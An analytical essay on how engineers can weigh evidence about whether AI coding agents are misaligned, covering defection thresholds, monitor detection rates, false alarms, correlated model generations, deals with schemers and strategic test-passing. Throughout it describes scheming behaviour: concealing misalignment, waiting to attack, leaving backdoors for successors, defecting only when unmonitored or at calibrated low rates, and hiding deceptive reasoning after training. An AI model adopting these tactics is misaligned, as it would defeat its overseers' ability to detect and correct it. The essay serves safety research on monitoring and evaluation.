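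In *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal (2024) argues that these pressures would produce premature attacks, because the most overconfident AI moves first. In one simulation, a thousand misaligned AIs each estimated how long they had to prepare to have a good chance of victory, for example 80 percent. Their estimates averaged ten years, the correct answer, with a standard deviation of two years. The first attack most often came after about 3.8 years and never close to ten. With ten AIs, the most likely time was 7.5 years, and the first attack had a decent chance of being on time only with three AIs.

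In a second simulation, developers released better and better AIs over five years. The later ones needed less preparation and made more accurate estimates, but the early ones had a head start. Across 10,000 runs, the median first attack came 7.6 years too early.

These AIs attack early because they overestimate their chances, so that q is well above p, not because they are willing to act at low odds. The result depends on the AIs making independent mistakes. A thousand copies of one model would probably share a misjudgement and act more like one AI. titotal expects a great variety of AIs, trained in very different ways, which would make their mistakes more independent. An extremely cautious AI might wait until it was almost certain of winning, but titotal sees no reason to think that every AI would be so cautious.

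### The case for patience

An AI that can't preserve its own goal may still have successors with similar goals. Carlsmith expects GPT-6's values to be much more like GPT-8's than like a typical human's, because their architectures and training data would be similar. GPT-6 might then behave well, conceal its misalignment and leave a security hole in code for GPT-8 to use. Similar goals would raise s without any effort by GPT-6, and they also affect how much evidence several generations can provide together. Carlsmith adds that different training could make AIs' motives diverge more than people's usually do.

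AIs with different goals might cooperate too. GPT-6 could help GPT-8 escape in return for a share of the power GPT-8 won. But GPT-8 might not exist yet when GPT-6 had to decide, and once free it could refuse to share that power. Yudkowsky has suggested that sufficiently capable AIs could predict each other well enough to keep such bargains. Carlsmith takes the possibility seriously but doubts that models only somewhat above human level could rely on it.

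Overseers can get no warning of a revolt if the plotters are patient. In a planned mutiny, discontent spreads gradually and the plotters grow stronger, but the captain sees nothing because the plotters know they would fail if they moved too soon. For an AI, the relevant abilities are taking over, deceiving people, and judging whether it could win. If it becomes good at deception and judgement before it becomes able to take over, its first attempt may succeed, even if all three abilities improve smoothly.

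The comparison is less convincing if the crew lacks discipline. One impatient sailor can expose the whole crew, much as titotal's most overconfident AI does. Sailors who hide their plans for a mutiny may also get caught stealing from the stores. Similarly, AIs could make no failed takeover attempts but still defect in many smaller ways, which would give developers some warning.

### Poor judgement, smaller aims and deals

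These calculations assume that the AI weighs its options sensibly. Weak systems may not, so some might attempt defection when they have almost no chance of success, or pass up a good chance. Training rewards a coding agent for understanding servers and software, but it may do little to improve the agent's reasoning about whether its goals will survive retraining. But an AI with even a 5 percent chance of disempowering humanity would have to be very capable, so it would probably reason well about most things, including when to act. There is less reason to expect this of an AI attempting a modest defection such as copying a password, which takes much less ability.

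An AI may also never think of defecting. Carlsmith lists considering a rogue plan as a condition for acting on it, and notes that an AI could overlook a plan it would have liked. It would then not defect even if q were far above its threshold.

Takeover is also an unusual ambition, and an AI that considers it may prefer a smaller aim. Each aim has its own chance of success and its own threshold. Suppose the coding agent has a 5 percent chance of an escape that it values at 1, and a 50 percent chance of stealing a password file that it values at 0.2. If failure carries no penalty, the theft is worth 0.1 on average and the escape is worth 0.05. The agent might also do better by earning money lawfully, or by admitting that its goals differ from its developers' and asking for something.

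Developers could encourage that last option by offering to pay. *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), by Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, discusses deals with misaligned AIs that are too weak to have a reasonable chance of taking over. Developers might pay such AIs to reveal their misalignment and cooperate (summarised in Buck, *Linkpost*, 2025). AIs powerful enough to take over would probably refuse, but weaker ones might have no better option.

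The threshold formula determines how much a deal must be worth for an AI to accept it. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, an AI with a 20 percent chance of success should accept any deal worth more than 0.2, while one with a 95 percent chance would want more than 0.95. A comment on *Making deals with early schemers* argues that the case for offering deals is especially strong because some schemers may have bounded wants. If an AI gets most of what it wants from a small part of the universe's resources, a developer could satisfy it without giving up very much, whereas a paperclip maximiser would require far more.

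The AI also has to believe that the developer will deliver the reward. A reward worth 0.5 is worth only 0.15 to an AI that sees a 30 percent chance of receiving it, which isn't enough to dissuade the AI from attempting a defection with a 20 percent chance of success. Carlsmith, in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, is more optimistic about short-term rewards than long-term ones because they are easier to ensure. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* similarly recommends prioritizing deals that both sides can complete soon and verify.

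Carlsmith identifies further difficulties. Developers may not know what the AI wants, though money or computing power would help with most goals. They also have to make the reward depend on cooperation they can verify, or the AI might use it to defect. And the reward needed to secure cooperation has to be worth giving, which may not be possible if the AI has long-term, insatiable goals.

Deals could also reveal something about an AI's motives before it tried to defect. The comment on *Making deals with early schemers* proposes treating acceptance as evidence that the AI was scheming, and paying more if the AI can prove it was misaligned. The extra payment matters because an aligned AI might also confess if a confession alone earned the reward.

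## What one generation's restraint is worth as evidence

If the agent has accepted no deal and confessed to nothing, the engineers can judge it only by its conduct. If a whole generation passes without an observed defection, how much they should change their beliefs depends on two probabilities. One is the attempt probability, a, which an engineer can calculate from her threshold distribution. The other is the *detection chance*, d, the probability that, if the agent attempts to defect, somebody notices and recognises it as an attempt to defect.

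Under M, observers see a defection only if the agent tries and they notice, which has probability a × d. They see nothing with probability 1 − a × d. Under A the agent never tries, so they are certain to see nothing. The likelihood ratio in favour of A is therefore

1 / (1 − a × d)

The engineer who thought a misaligned agent had an even chance of trying something noticeable was assuming that a × d was 0.5, which gives her ratio of 2. Most combinations of a and d give a lower ratio.

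| | d = 0.1 | d = 0.5 | d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.1 | 1.01 | 1.05 | 1.10 |
| a = 0.5 | 1.05 | 1.33 | 1.82 |
| a = 0.9 | 1.10 | 1.82 | 5.26 |

The ratio approaches 1 as either factor approaches zero. A clean record provides no evidence if the agent would not have tried anyway, even under perfect monitoring, or if nobody could have caught it, even when it would certainly have tried.

A clean record can also hide an attempt. With a and d both at 0.5, a misaligned agent finishes the generation with a clean record 75 percent of the time. In 50 percent of cases it doesn't try, and in 25 percent it tries and nobody notices. A misaligned agent's clean record therefore has a one-in-three chance of hiding an attempt.

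### What pushes the two factors down

The value of a falls when an attempt looks hopeless or unnecessary to the agent, for example because permissions are strict, it knows about a monitor, or it suspects that the passwords within its reach are fake. The value of d falls when monitoring has gaps or reviewers mistake sabotage for a bug.

OpenAI uses one of its models to monitor the coding agents its staff use. According to the technology news site SecurityBrief New Zealand, it monitored tens of millions of agent runs over five months, and no real conversation triggered the highest severity level, which covers coherent scheming. About 1,000 triggered moderate alerts, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the system. The monitor also flagged every incident that employees had reported separately. This suggests that d is high for misconduct an employee would recognise, but it provides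 little evidence about attempts that employees and the monitor would both miss.

AiNews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* reports that less than 0.1 percent of agent activity falls outside the monitoring, mostly in custom or local deployments. Even so, d could be well below 0.999, because a misaligned agent that could recognise an unmonitored deployment would save its attempt for one. If it had an even chance of finding one in time, and would otherwise act under monitoring, d could not be much above 0.5.

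Raising one of the two factors therefore tends to lower the other. Suppose a conspicuous monitor would catch 90 percent of attempts but deters the agent so well that a is only 0.05. Restraint then gives a ratio of 1.05. A monitor the agent doesn't know about might catch only half of all attempts, but if a is 0.4, the ratio is 1.25. The company may still prefer the conspicuous monitor, because it wants to prevent defections more than to learn about them.

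An engineer who is unsure about both factors can't simply multiply her average estimates. Suppose she thinks a misaligned agent is equally likely to be reckless but well hidden, with a = 0.8 and d = 0.1, or timid and easy to catch, with a = 0.1 and d = 0.8. Both averages are 0.45, and multiplying them would lead to a ratio of 1.25. But a × d is 0.08 in either case, so the ratio is 1.09.

### False alarms

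Monitors also raise alarms about agents that have done nothing wrong. Suppose the chance of an alarm during one generation is 10 percent if the agent is misaligned and 1 percent if it is aligned. The chance of no alarm is then 90 percent for a misaligned agent and 99 percent for an aligned one, a likelihood ratio of 1.10 in favour of alignment. An alarm gives a ratio of 10 in favour of misalignment. An engineer who starts at even odds would put the chance of misalignment at 48 percent after a generation with no alarm and at 91 percent after an alarm.

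About 24 independent silent generations offset one alarm, because 1.10 to the 24th power is roughly 10. A company that replaces its agent once a year would need 24 years. Even if all its agents were aligned, it would have a 21 percent chance of at least one false alarm in that time.

The two possible results balance, so this is not a bias towards suspicion. At even odds, the engineer gives an alarm a 5.5 percent chance and silence a 94.5 percent chance. Her two possible later beliefs, weighted by these chances, average 50 percent, which is where she started. Silence changes her belief only a little because she expected it under either hypothesis.

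The engineer would be right to spend far more effort on an alarm than on a quiet month, and to object if a colleague said two quiet successors had settled the question. But she shouldn't treat the alarm as proof, because if she had started with a 1 percent chance of misalignment, the alarm would raise it to only 9 percent. She also can't ignore silence entirely, since if an alarm is evidence for M, its absence must be some evidence for A.

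The figure of 24 depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. Let f be the probability of a false alarm, and suppose it is the same under both hypotheses and independent of real attempts. Silence has probability (1 − f)(1 − a × d) under M and 1 − f under A, so 1 − f cancels and leaves the original ratio, 1 / (1 − a × d). False alarms therefore make silence rarer without changing its value as evidence, but they make an alarm weaker evidence. If f were 5 percent instead of 1 percent, silence would still give a ratio of 1.10, but an alarm would give only about 2.7, and ten or eleven silent generations, rather than 24, would offset it.

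These values also apply only before anyone investigates. Once the engineers have read the log behind an alarm, they should judge what the agent did, which may be much stronger or weaker evidence than the alarm alone.

### When the detectors are wrong

In 2026, researchers testing models for covert scheming found two large errors in their own detectors. They had built on a community-made version of tests from Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for scheming. Each test put a model in an isolated computer environment with a task and up to 20 turns to act. A memo told the model either that it was under evaluation or that it was in real use.

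In one scenario, the model kept its own goal but learned that a harmful successor was about to be deployed alongside it. The standard detector, which checked only for covert action such as sabotaging the successor, recorded a response from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in 12 percent of runs. The researchers then built a classifier that also counted open objections, and it recorded a response in all 60 runs. In 88 percent of those runs, the model stated its concern in its report and recommended against deployment.

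Another model, Minimax-M3, had detector rates of 8 percent or less in all four versions of the scenario. The researchers thought it did nothing and nearly dropped it from the study. But it had responded in 79 percent of runs with the harmful successor, almost always openly.

The detector correctly showed that these models seldom acted covertly. The mistake was to assume that a model did nothing whenever the detector flagged nothing, which could badly distort an estimate of a. A model that does nothing may not have noticed the opportunity, in which case a was close to zero and its restraint is very weak evidence, whereas a model that objects has plainly understood the situation and used a legitimate way to respond.

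Counting open objection and inaction as the same result can even reverse the evidence. Suppose an aligned model would object 80 percent of the time and do nothing 20 percent of the time, while a misaligned one would object 40 percent of the time, do nothing 40 percent of the time, and commit sabotage 20 percent of the time. If a detector catches all sabotage and records nothing else, the absence of a detection favours alignment by a likelihood ratio of 1.25. That understates the evidence from an open objection, which favours alignment by a ratio of 2, and it gets the direction wrong for inaction, which favours misalignment by a ratio of 2.

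The other error made the test report scheming that had not happened. OpenAI's o1 appeared to behave much worse when it believed that nobody was evaluating it, with a gap of 0.40, by far the largest in the project. The test had created an empty output file, so on the model's first turn, when it had only read files, the scoring program found the required items missing and recorded a covert violation. Nothing the model did later could cancel that record. Of the 712 runs affected, 676 were false positives, and the gap for o1 disappeared once the researchers fixed the program.

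The alarm went off in nearly every run in which a model read a file before writing one. An aligned model would have triggered it about as often as a misaligned one, so the alarm should have left the odds of misalignment almost unchanged. An engineer who had assumed a false-alarm rate of 1 percent might have multiplied those odds by ten.

Both mistakes were systematic, so more runs would not have exposed them. The researchers concluded that reading ten transcripts beforehand would have caught both. Their new classifier matched the human labels on all 35 transcripts that they had not used to tune it, but one person had supplied those labels, and 35 correct answers out of 35 are compatible with an error rate as high as 8 percent.

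Researchers can just as easily misjudge whether a model thinks it is being watched. Models remarked on a possible evaluation in 60 to 87 percent of runs when the memo openly mentioned logging and review, and in 0 to 40 percent when the memo was mundane, though the mundane memo had only ten runs per model. The models' conduct did not differ between evaluation and real use with either memo.

### Telling slips from intent

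Even when a detector correctly reports what an agent did, the agent may not have meant to do it. A coding agent that deletes a log could be defecting by covering its tracks, or it could have just misread an instruction.

Mahadew and Shock (2026), in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, study this problem in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect, where "defect" is the name of a move. In any single round, each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. With probability ε, the game switches a player's intended move to the other one. Mahadew and Shock's player uses Bayes' rule to infer the opponent's hidden intention from the moves.

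After a single defection, the player should think a slip more likely than hostile intent only if its prior confidence in the opponent was above 1 − ε. This threshold is 95 percent when noise is 5 percent, and it rises as slips become rarer. If the player was 90 percent confident, the probability of an accidental defection is 0.9 × 0.05, or 0.045, and that of a deliberate one is 0.1 × 0.95, or 0.095, so the chance that the defection was a slip is about 32 percent.

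A longer record makes the judgement easier. Over five rounds, the player could attribute up to two defections to noise at every noise level that Mahadew and Shock checked. At 15 percent noise, an opponent who meant to cooperate throughout would stay within that limit 97 percent of the time, and a hostile one only 3 percent of the time.

But when two such players met, their cooperation collapsed as noise rose from 10 to 15 percent. They could still tell accidents from hostility, but real hostility had become more common because each player retaliated and learned to expect retaliation. Their estimate of the chance that an opponent would remain cooperative for five rounds fell from 61 to 26 percent. Cooperation did not collapse in this way against an opponent that followed a fixed rule of copying the other player's last move.

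Developers could cause something similar if their agents expect punishment for honest mistakes. A company that shuts down agents over bugs gives them less to gain from behaving harmlessly, which lowers the chance of success at which any misaligned ones would try to defect.

But the game is much simpler than the engineers' problem. Mahadew and Shock give their player the true noise rate, whereas nobody knows how often a new coding agent will delete a log by accident. A hostile opponent in their test also intends to defect in every round, so at 5 percent noise one defection is 19 times as likely from a hostile opponent as from a cooperative one. A misaligned coding agent might attempt sabotage only once in a generation, so a suspicious event would be much weaker evidence against it. It could also choose sabotage that looks like a common bug.

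Unlike a player who sees only two kinds of move, the engineers can examine what the agent's errors have in common. Accidental deletions should affect all sorts of logs. If the agent deletes only logs that record access to the password file, carelessness is a poor explanation, even if the total number of deletions is no higher than expected.

### When success would leave no observers

If the agent escapes, the engineers will still be around to discover it, but a successful takeover might leave nobody to record it. Any generation whose record people can study therefore did not carry out such a takeover, and it is not obvious how to allow for that.

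Suppose a misaligned AI has a 20 percent chance of attempting a takeover (a = 0.2) and a 30 percent chance of succeeding if it tries (p = 0.3). Suppose also that success would kill everyone and that people notice half of all failed attempts (d = 0.5). In 1,000 worlds with such an AI, it tries in 200 and succeeds in 60. People notice 70 of the 140 failures. That leaves 870 worlds in which people are alive and have noticed no attempt. With an aligned AI, this would be true in all 1,000 worlds. This evidence therefore favours the AI being aligned by a ratio of 1,000/870, or about 1.15.

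One might object that the 60 dead worlds should not count, because people could never have found themselves in them. If they are excluded, 870 of the remaining 940 misaligned worlds are silent, so the ratio becomes 940/870, or about 1.08, and roughly half the evidence is lost.

The objection resembles an argument about natural disasters by Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010). They argue that the historical record makes events that would have prevented our existence look rarer than they are, because we can't find one in our own past. In their example, a huge volcanic eruption has a 50 percent chance of occurring in a given period, and humanity has a 10 percent chance of surviving it. Only one in eleven of the histories with survivors includes an eruption, so the true chance is 5.5 times the frequency in those histories. This factor grows without limit as the chance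 of survival goes to zero, and they conclude that people should put no trust in estimates from the historical record when an event would be sure to kill everyone.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this argument ignores the evidence from survival. Given that people survived, the record does tend to contain too few eruptions. But their survival is also evidence that eruptions are rare, and the two effects cancel. Ignoring that evidence is base-rate neglect, the error of interpreting a test result without considering how common the condition was before the test.

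To show that it doesn't matter whose survival is at stake, Thomas compares Jack, who lives on Earth, with Jill, who lives on Mars and would have survived any eruption on Earth. Jill can obviously treat the absence of a fatal eruption as evidence that eruptions are rare. Jack knows everything about Earth's history that she knows. The only relevant difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill. That has no bearing on how often volcanoes erupt, so they should reach the same conclusion. If Jill were watching the AI, she would compare all 1,000 misaligned worlds with all 1,000 aligned ones and get 1.15.

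The post *Against Anthropic Shadow* reaches the same conclusion using a game of Russian roulette. You pick one of two guns at random. One fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. You pull the trigger, survive, and must play again with either gun. If your survival were not evidence about which gun you hold, you would have no reason to keep it. But players who keep their gun survive both rounds about half the time, while players who switch survive both about once in 1,000 times, because they have to survive the dangerous gun once.

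A commenter objected that people see only the worlds in which they survive and should account for this when estimating probabilities, but later disowned the argument. Philosophers have debated a similar case, in which a prisoner survives a firing squad and wonders whether the marksmen meant to miss. *Firing squads and fine-tuning* (2005) argues that she may treat her survival as evidence that they did, and attributes the opposing view to confusion about which facts she should take as background.

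The smaller ratio can still be defended on special assumptions. According to *Against Anthropic Shadow*, the original argument works if there are a great many inhabited planets and people reason as though they were a random draw only from observers at the same point in their planet's history. Some such observers would then exist however dangerous the typical planet was, so their existence would not be evidence about the danger. But "the same point" is hard to define for alien civilisations, and the effect disappears under most other choices of which observers to include. Thomas also relies on a contestable principle, that people should match their beliefs to known chances even when the outcome affects how many observers there will be, but giving it up would undermine a lot of ordinary reasoning about coins and dice. The case for counting survival as evidence is stronger, and it favours a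 ratio of 1.15.

An engineer who sets her odds today, and has already taken into account that no AI has killed everyone, should use 1.08 so that she doesn't count her survival twice. The ratio of 1.15 applies to the odds she held before the generation was released.

Whether survival is counted as evidence hardly matters when p is near zero, since people would have survived whatever the AI wanted, but it matters a great deal for a powerful AI. If p were 0.9 and the other numbers stayed the same, a silent generation would give a ratio of 1.23 with survival counted and 1.01 without it.

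## How evidence from many generations combines

Suppose the software company replaces its coding agent every year, and five generations in a row pass without an observed defection. The agents believed their chances of success, q, were 5, 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent, and the engineers would have caught any attempt (d = 1). One engineer starts at even odds between M and A. She doesn't know where a misaligned agent's threshold would lie, so she treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Then F(q) = q, so a misaligned agent of the fifth generation would have had a 40 percent chance of trying to defect.

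For now, M and A apply to the whole series, so the company's methods either always produce misaligned agents or always produce aligned ones.

### Separate thresholds and a shared threshold

The engineer can multiply the five likelihood ratios only if the generations' choices are independent under M. They would be independent if each round of training gave the agent a threshold unrelated to the last. The chance that five misaligned agents would all hold back is then 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.60, or 0.29. The combined likelihood ratio is 3.5 in favour of A, and the probability of M falls from 50 to 22 percent.

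Now suppose all five agents have the same threshold. If the fifth holds back at 0.40, the threshold is above 0.40, so the first four must have held back too. The chance that all five hold back is therefore 0.60, the same as for the fifth alone. The ratio is only 1.7, and M falls to 38 percent.

| Generation | q | Ratio so far, separate thresholds | Ratio so far, shared threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
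| First | 0.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Second | 0.10 | 1.17 | 1.11 |
| Third | 0.20 | 1.46 | 1.25 |
| Fourth | 0.30 | 2.09 | 1.43 |
| Fifth | 0.40 | 3.48 | 1.67 |

In general, if each generation has its own threshold, the combined ratio with full detection is 1 divided by the product of all the terms 1 − F(q). If the generations share one threshold, the ratio is 1 / (1 − F(highest q)).

With a shared threshold, a new generation adds only the probability between the previous highest q and its own. When q rises from 0.10 to 0.20, the third agent can expose a misaligned series whose threshold is in that range. The probability of a threshold there was 10 percent at the start. A sixth agent at 0.50 would cover another 10 percent. A sixth agent at 0.40 would add nothing, and neither would one whose q had fallen to 0.25 because the company had tightened its security. With separate thresholds, another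 silent generation at 0.40 would raise the ratio from 3.5 to 5.8.

An engineer who thinks the two structures equally likely should average the probabilities of silence, 0.29 and 0.60, to get 0.44. This makes the ratio 2.25 and lowers M to 31 percent. Averaging the two ratios instead would give 2.6, which is too high. The silence should also change her view of the structure, because it is about twice as likely with a shared threshold as without one. If the agents are misaligned, the chance that they share a threshold is now 68 percent, so she should expect to learn less from the sixth generation than she would have expected at the start.

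The same mathematics applies to two AI models that check each other's work. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, ask how often both will accept the same false claim. If one model errs 10 percent of the time and the other 5 percent, both will err 0.5 percent of the time when their errors are independent. Both can err at most 5 percent of the time, which happens when the better model errs only where the worse one does.

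Likewise, five silent generations cannot be more probable than silence from the fifth alone. The five years of silence therefore count against misalignment by a factor of at least 1.7, however the agents are related, and by only that much if they share a threshold. This minimum assumes that the fifth agent, if misaligned, had a 40 percent chance of trying. If it would have preferred to leave the attempt to a stronger successor, that chance was lower, and so is the minimum.

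Imperfect detection narrows the difference between separate thresholds and a shared one. If the engineers would have caught each attempt with probability one half, the ratio is 1.8 with separate thresholds and 1.4 with a shared one. The early generations now provide some evidence even if the threshold is shared, because an agent with a low threshold would have tried several times and the engineers would have had to miss every attempt. The 1.4 figure assumes that they would miss for different reasons each year. If one blind spot hid either all the attempts or none, with equal probability, the ratio for a shared threshold would be only 1.25.

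### How much successive models have in common

Successive models from one company share much of their training text, methods and staff, so they may well have similar thresholds. Rival developers also train on text from the same internet. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that discussion of AI in the training text can itself make models aligned or misaligned, as a self-fulfilling prophecy. If that is right, models from several companies could have picked up the same inclinations from the same discussion.

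Nobody has measured the thresholds of real models, but researchers have measured how similar models are in other ways. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time on one leaderboard and 60 percent on another, about double the baseline rate or more. Agreement was higher between more accurate models, which suggests that later generations could be more alike than early ones. Models also tend to lean the same way on matters of opinion. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) found that the biases of most pairs of models were positively correlated, especially within a model family.

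Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, worked out how much such similarity costs. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were logically related, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. If k judges have an average correlation φ between their errors, the number of independent judges they are worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine judges provided about as much evidence as 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges of the same kind could not raise that number above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91 percent of the time, compared with the 99.99 percent expected from nine independent judges of the same quality.

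By the same formula, five generations with that correlation would count as about two independent ones. This is only an analogy, since the formula treats every judge as equally informative, while the fifth agent in the example is far more informative than the first. Judging sentences is also very different from deciding whether to steal a password.

Taking models from different developers helps only a little. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models from five families, using a simple classifier to read each model's internal activity. Errors had a correlation of 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families. If misaligned agents' decisions to hold back were correlated to the same degree, the fourth and fifth generations would give a combined ratio of 2.0 for models from one developer and 2.1 for models from two. The ratio would be 2.4 with independent thresholds and 1.7 with a shared threshold.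 Giving these two assumptions about thresholds equal probability also yields about 2.0, so an even split may be a reasonable starting point.

Studies of misconduct give more support to separate thresholds. In *AM-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents for harmful conduct, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 misbehaved in 12.5 percent of full scenarios, and its successor GPT-5.5 misbehaved substantially less often. Two smaller versions of GPT-5.4 misbehaved more often than the full model, at 14.3 and 18.5 percent. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) gave 12 open models the same narrow training on insecure code, and only two became consistently more misaligned. One was a large Qwen model, but three smaller Qwen models did not respond consistently.

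Models from the same developer differed most in a simulated year of business. Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, had 13 models run competing vending-machine businesses and email each other. They counted emails that contained false claims, manipulation, threats or proposals to fix prices. The rate of such emails ranged from 3.5 to 38.1 percent across models, with a typical spread of 10 percentage points among models from one developer. The developer averages were much closer, at about 15 percent for Anthropic, 11 percent for OpenAI and 12 percent for Google. When models vary this much, averages of three to five of them would usually differ by more than these four points by chance, so the results show no visible effect of developer.

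But most of these emails were false statements, and many may have been mistakes. Li and colleagues confirmed a misaligned intention in only 15 percent of the flagged emails for which they had a record of the sender's reasoning. Models that misbehave at different rates can also go wrong in similar ways. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026) found that the kinds of misconduct varied with model family as well as capability.

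If training can change a model's conduct this much between releases, it might also change whether the model is misaligned at all. The engineer would have to drop the assumption that M or A holds for the whole series. In the extreme case, each generation's alignment would be independent of the others', so the first four agents would provide no evidence about the fifth. She would have only the fifth agent's own ratio of 1.7, as she did with a shared threshold, although the agents would now have nothing in common.

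### Tests that an AI can plan for

Counting observations can also mislead within a single generation. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical company that runs a coding assistant through 1,000 tests. The company initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned. If it sees no defection, which here means deliberately writing insecure code, it uses the assistant 10,000 times.

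Suppose first that a misaligned assistant has an independent 1 percent chance of defecting on each task. Its chance of passing all 1,000 tests is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. A clean result therefore multiplies the odds that the assistant is aligned by about 23,000.

Now suppose the assistant can choose its rate of defection, p, and cannot tell a test from real use. It gains 1 each time it defects in real use. It gains nothing from complying, and nothing if the company rejects it, so it is indifferent between those two outcomes. Its expected gain is

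(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ × p × 10,000

The first term is the model's chance of passing the tests, and the rest is the number of times it would then defect. A high p would get it caught, and a very low p would gain it little. Its best choice is p = 1/1,001, at which it passes with probability 0.37. A clean result then favors alignment by a ratio of only 2.7, and the chance of misalignment falls from 50 to 27 percent, even though the company has run the same 1,000 tests.

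More tests would not raise this ratio. With 10,000 tests, the assistant would lower its rate to 1 in 10,001 and still pass 37 percent of the time. The extra tests would still help, because an assistant that passed would write about one piece of insecure code in real use instead of ten. In *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024) distinguish these two benefits of testing, screening out a misaligned AI and disciplining one that gets through. They show that a developer able to commit to a testing scheme can get as much of either benefit as it likes by running more tests.

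The ratio of 2.7 is sensitive to the assumption of indifference. Kovařík and colleagues' formula implies that if the assistant valued each harmless task in real use at just over a thousandth of the value of a defection, it would never defect, so it would pass every time and the ratio would be 1. If it instead disliked complying by a thousandth of the value of a defection, it would defect on about 1 task in 500 and pass 14 percent of the time, for a ratio of 7.4. No developer knows an AI's preferences this precisely, so the example is more useful as a warning against multiplying a thousand ratios than as an estimate of what tests are worth.

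The assistant may also see clues about whether it is in a test or in real use. Suppose real use often contains a sign that no test could reproduce. A misaligned assistant can defect only when it sees that sign and comply otherwise. It will then pass any number of tests, so the tests provide no evidence about its motives. If instead only tests contain telltale signs, and they often do, the assistant's best opportunity to defect is a task without them. Some of those tasks will be well-made tests, so it can get caught, and adding tests can help.

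Kovařík and colleagues add that even a perfectly realistic test would miss harmful acts that evaluators take for honest mistakes.

### Training against observed misbehaviour

Developers watch for misbehaviour and train models to stop it. This training may remove the cause, but it may also teach a model to avoid only the misbehaviour that developers can see. Kovařík and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI penalised a reasoning model for showing deceptive intentions in its written reasoning. The model eventually learned to hide these signs and continued the original misbehaviour.

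Suppose the engineers catch a sixth coding agent copying a password file. They retrain it and think there is an even chance that it is now aligned. If it is not, they think it has a 40 percent chance of trying something again in the following year. If they would detect every attempt, a year in which they catch nothing gives a ratio of 1.7 and lowers the chance of misalignment to 38 percent. But if a misaligned agent would have learned to avoid their detectors, so that they would catch only a quarter of its attempts, the ratio is 1.1 and the chance falls only to 47 percent. The agent may also have learned that attempts at these odds end badly, and raised its threshold for trying. It would then wait until its chances improved, and the silent year would be no evidence that it is aligned.

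The problem is worse if developers keep retraining until a model passes. An aligned model passes at once, but a misaligned one also passes after enough rounds, whether or not its aims have changed. The released model's pass therefore gives a likelihood ratio close to 1. The number of rounds it needed is better evidence, and so are its results on tests the developers never used to guide its training.

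*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* describes evidence that this can happen. When researchers suppressed the internal activity a model used to recognise evaluations, it misbehaved more, which suggests its near-zero rate of misbehaviour had partly depended on noticing the tests. The paper also cites work in which training against scheming only partly stopped models from changing their behaviour under oversight. One explanation it gives is that training favours any model that meets the developers' criteria, including one that behaves well only when watched.

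The training can still make the company much safer, for example by turning half of all misaligned agents into aligned ones. The engineers should be more confident because they have reason to think the training works, but they shouldn't also count the silence it was bound to produce as independent evidence.

### When each generation helps to build the next

Generations can also resemble one another because one builds the next. In August 2026 EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, published a mathematical model of this process. The model divides the AI labour used to build new systems into cooperative labour, which tends to produce systems that are easier to oversee and correct, and uncooperative labour, which tends to produce systems that resist oversight and pass that tendency on to their own successors.

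The two pools are not quite symmetrical. Well-meaning people and cooperative AIs sometimes produce uncooperative systems by accident, which EleutherAI calls leakage, while uncooperative AIs never produce cooperative ones by accident. However, developers shrink the uncooperative pool by correcting the misbehaviour they find.

How much they find depends on a race. People and cooperative AIs build up a stock of monitoring methods, m. Against it stands a stock of ways for misbehaviour to go unnoticed, e, which grows as AI systems become more complex and as uncooperative ones work on evasion. The observed share of misbehaviour is

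m / (m + e)

In EleutherAI's central estimate, 5 percent of AI labour is uncooperative today and developers observe half of it, so the visible rate is 2.5 percent. If nobody changes policy, the uncooperative share eventually settles at about 25 percent, above the 10 percent that EleutherAI treats as high risk. About three times as much monitoring would keep the share below 10 percent.

Because many of the inputs are only informed guesses, EleutherAI also ran the model with random values for seven of them. The uncooperative share stayed below 10 percent in 35 percent of these simulations. EleutherAI then tested what an observer could learn from visible misbehaviour at the point where AI contributes as much as people do to building new AI. The chance of a good outcome rose to 60 percent if misbehaviour was no higher than today, and fell to 29 percent if it was higher.

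A low reading favours a good outcome by a likelihood ratio of 2.8, while a high reading favours a bad outcome by only 1.3. When AI contributes five times as much as people, a low reading gives a 79 percent chance of a good outcome, a likelihood ratio of about 7. Low readings are stronger evidence than high ones because they are less common. The published percentages imply that only about a fifth of the simulated worlds produce a low reading at either point.

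Even so, low readings never prove that a path is good. For every good path, EleutherAI found a bad one whose rate of visible misbehaviour stayed within two percentage points of the good path's rate indefinitely. That is a wide margin when the visible rate starts at 2.5 percent, so more precise measurement might separate some of these pairs. Many bad paths, however, resemble no good one. By the time AI and people contribute equally, a third of the simulated paths differ from every good path by more than a percentage point.

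Observers usually get some warning because evasion takes time to develop. If a new generation is suddenly much less cooperative, it has to do some work before it can develop new ways to hide, so observed misbehaviour rises temporarily. If cooperation declines slowly, there may be no such rise, because evasion can keep pace.

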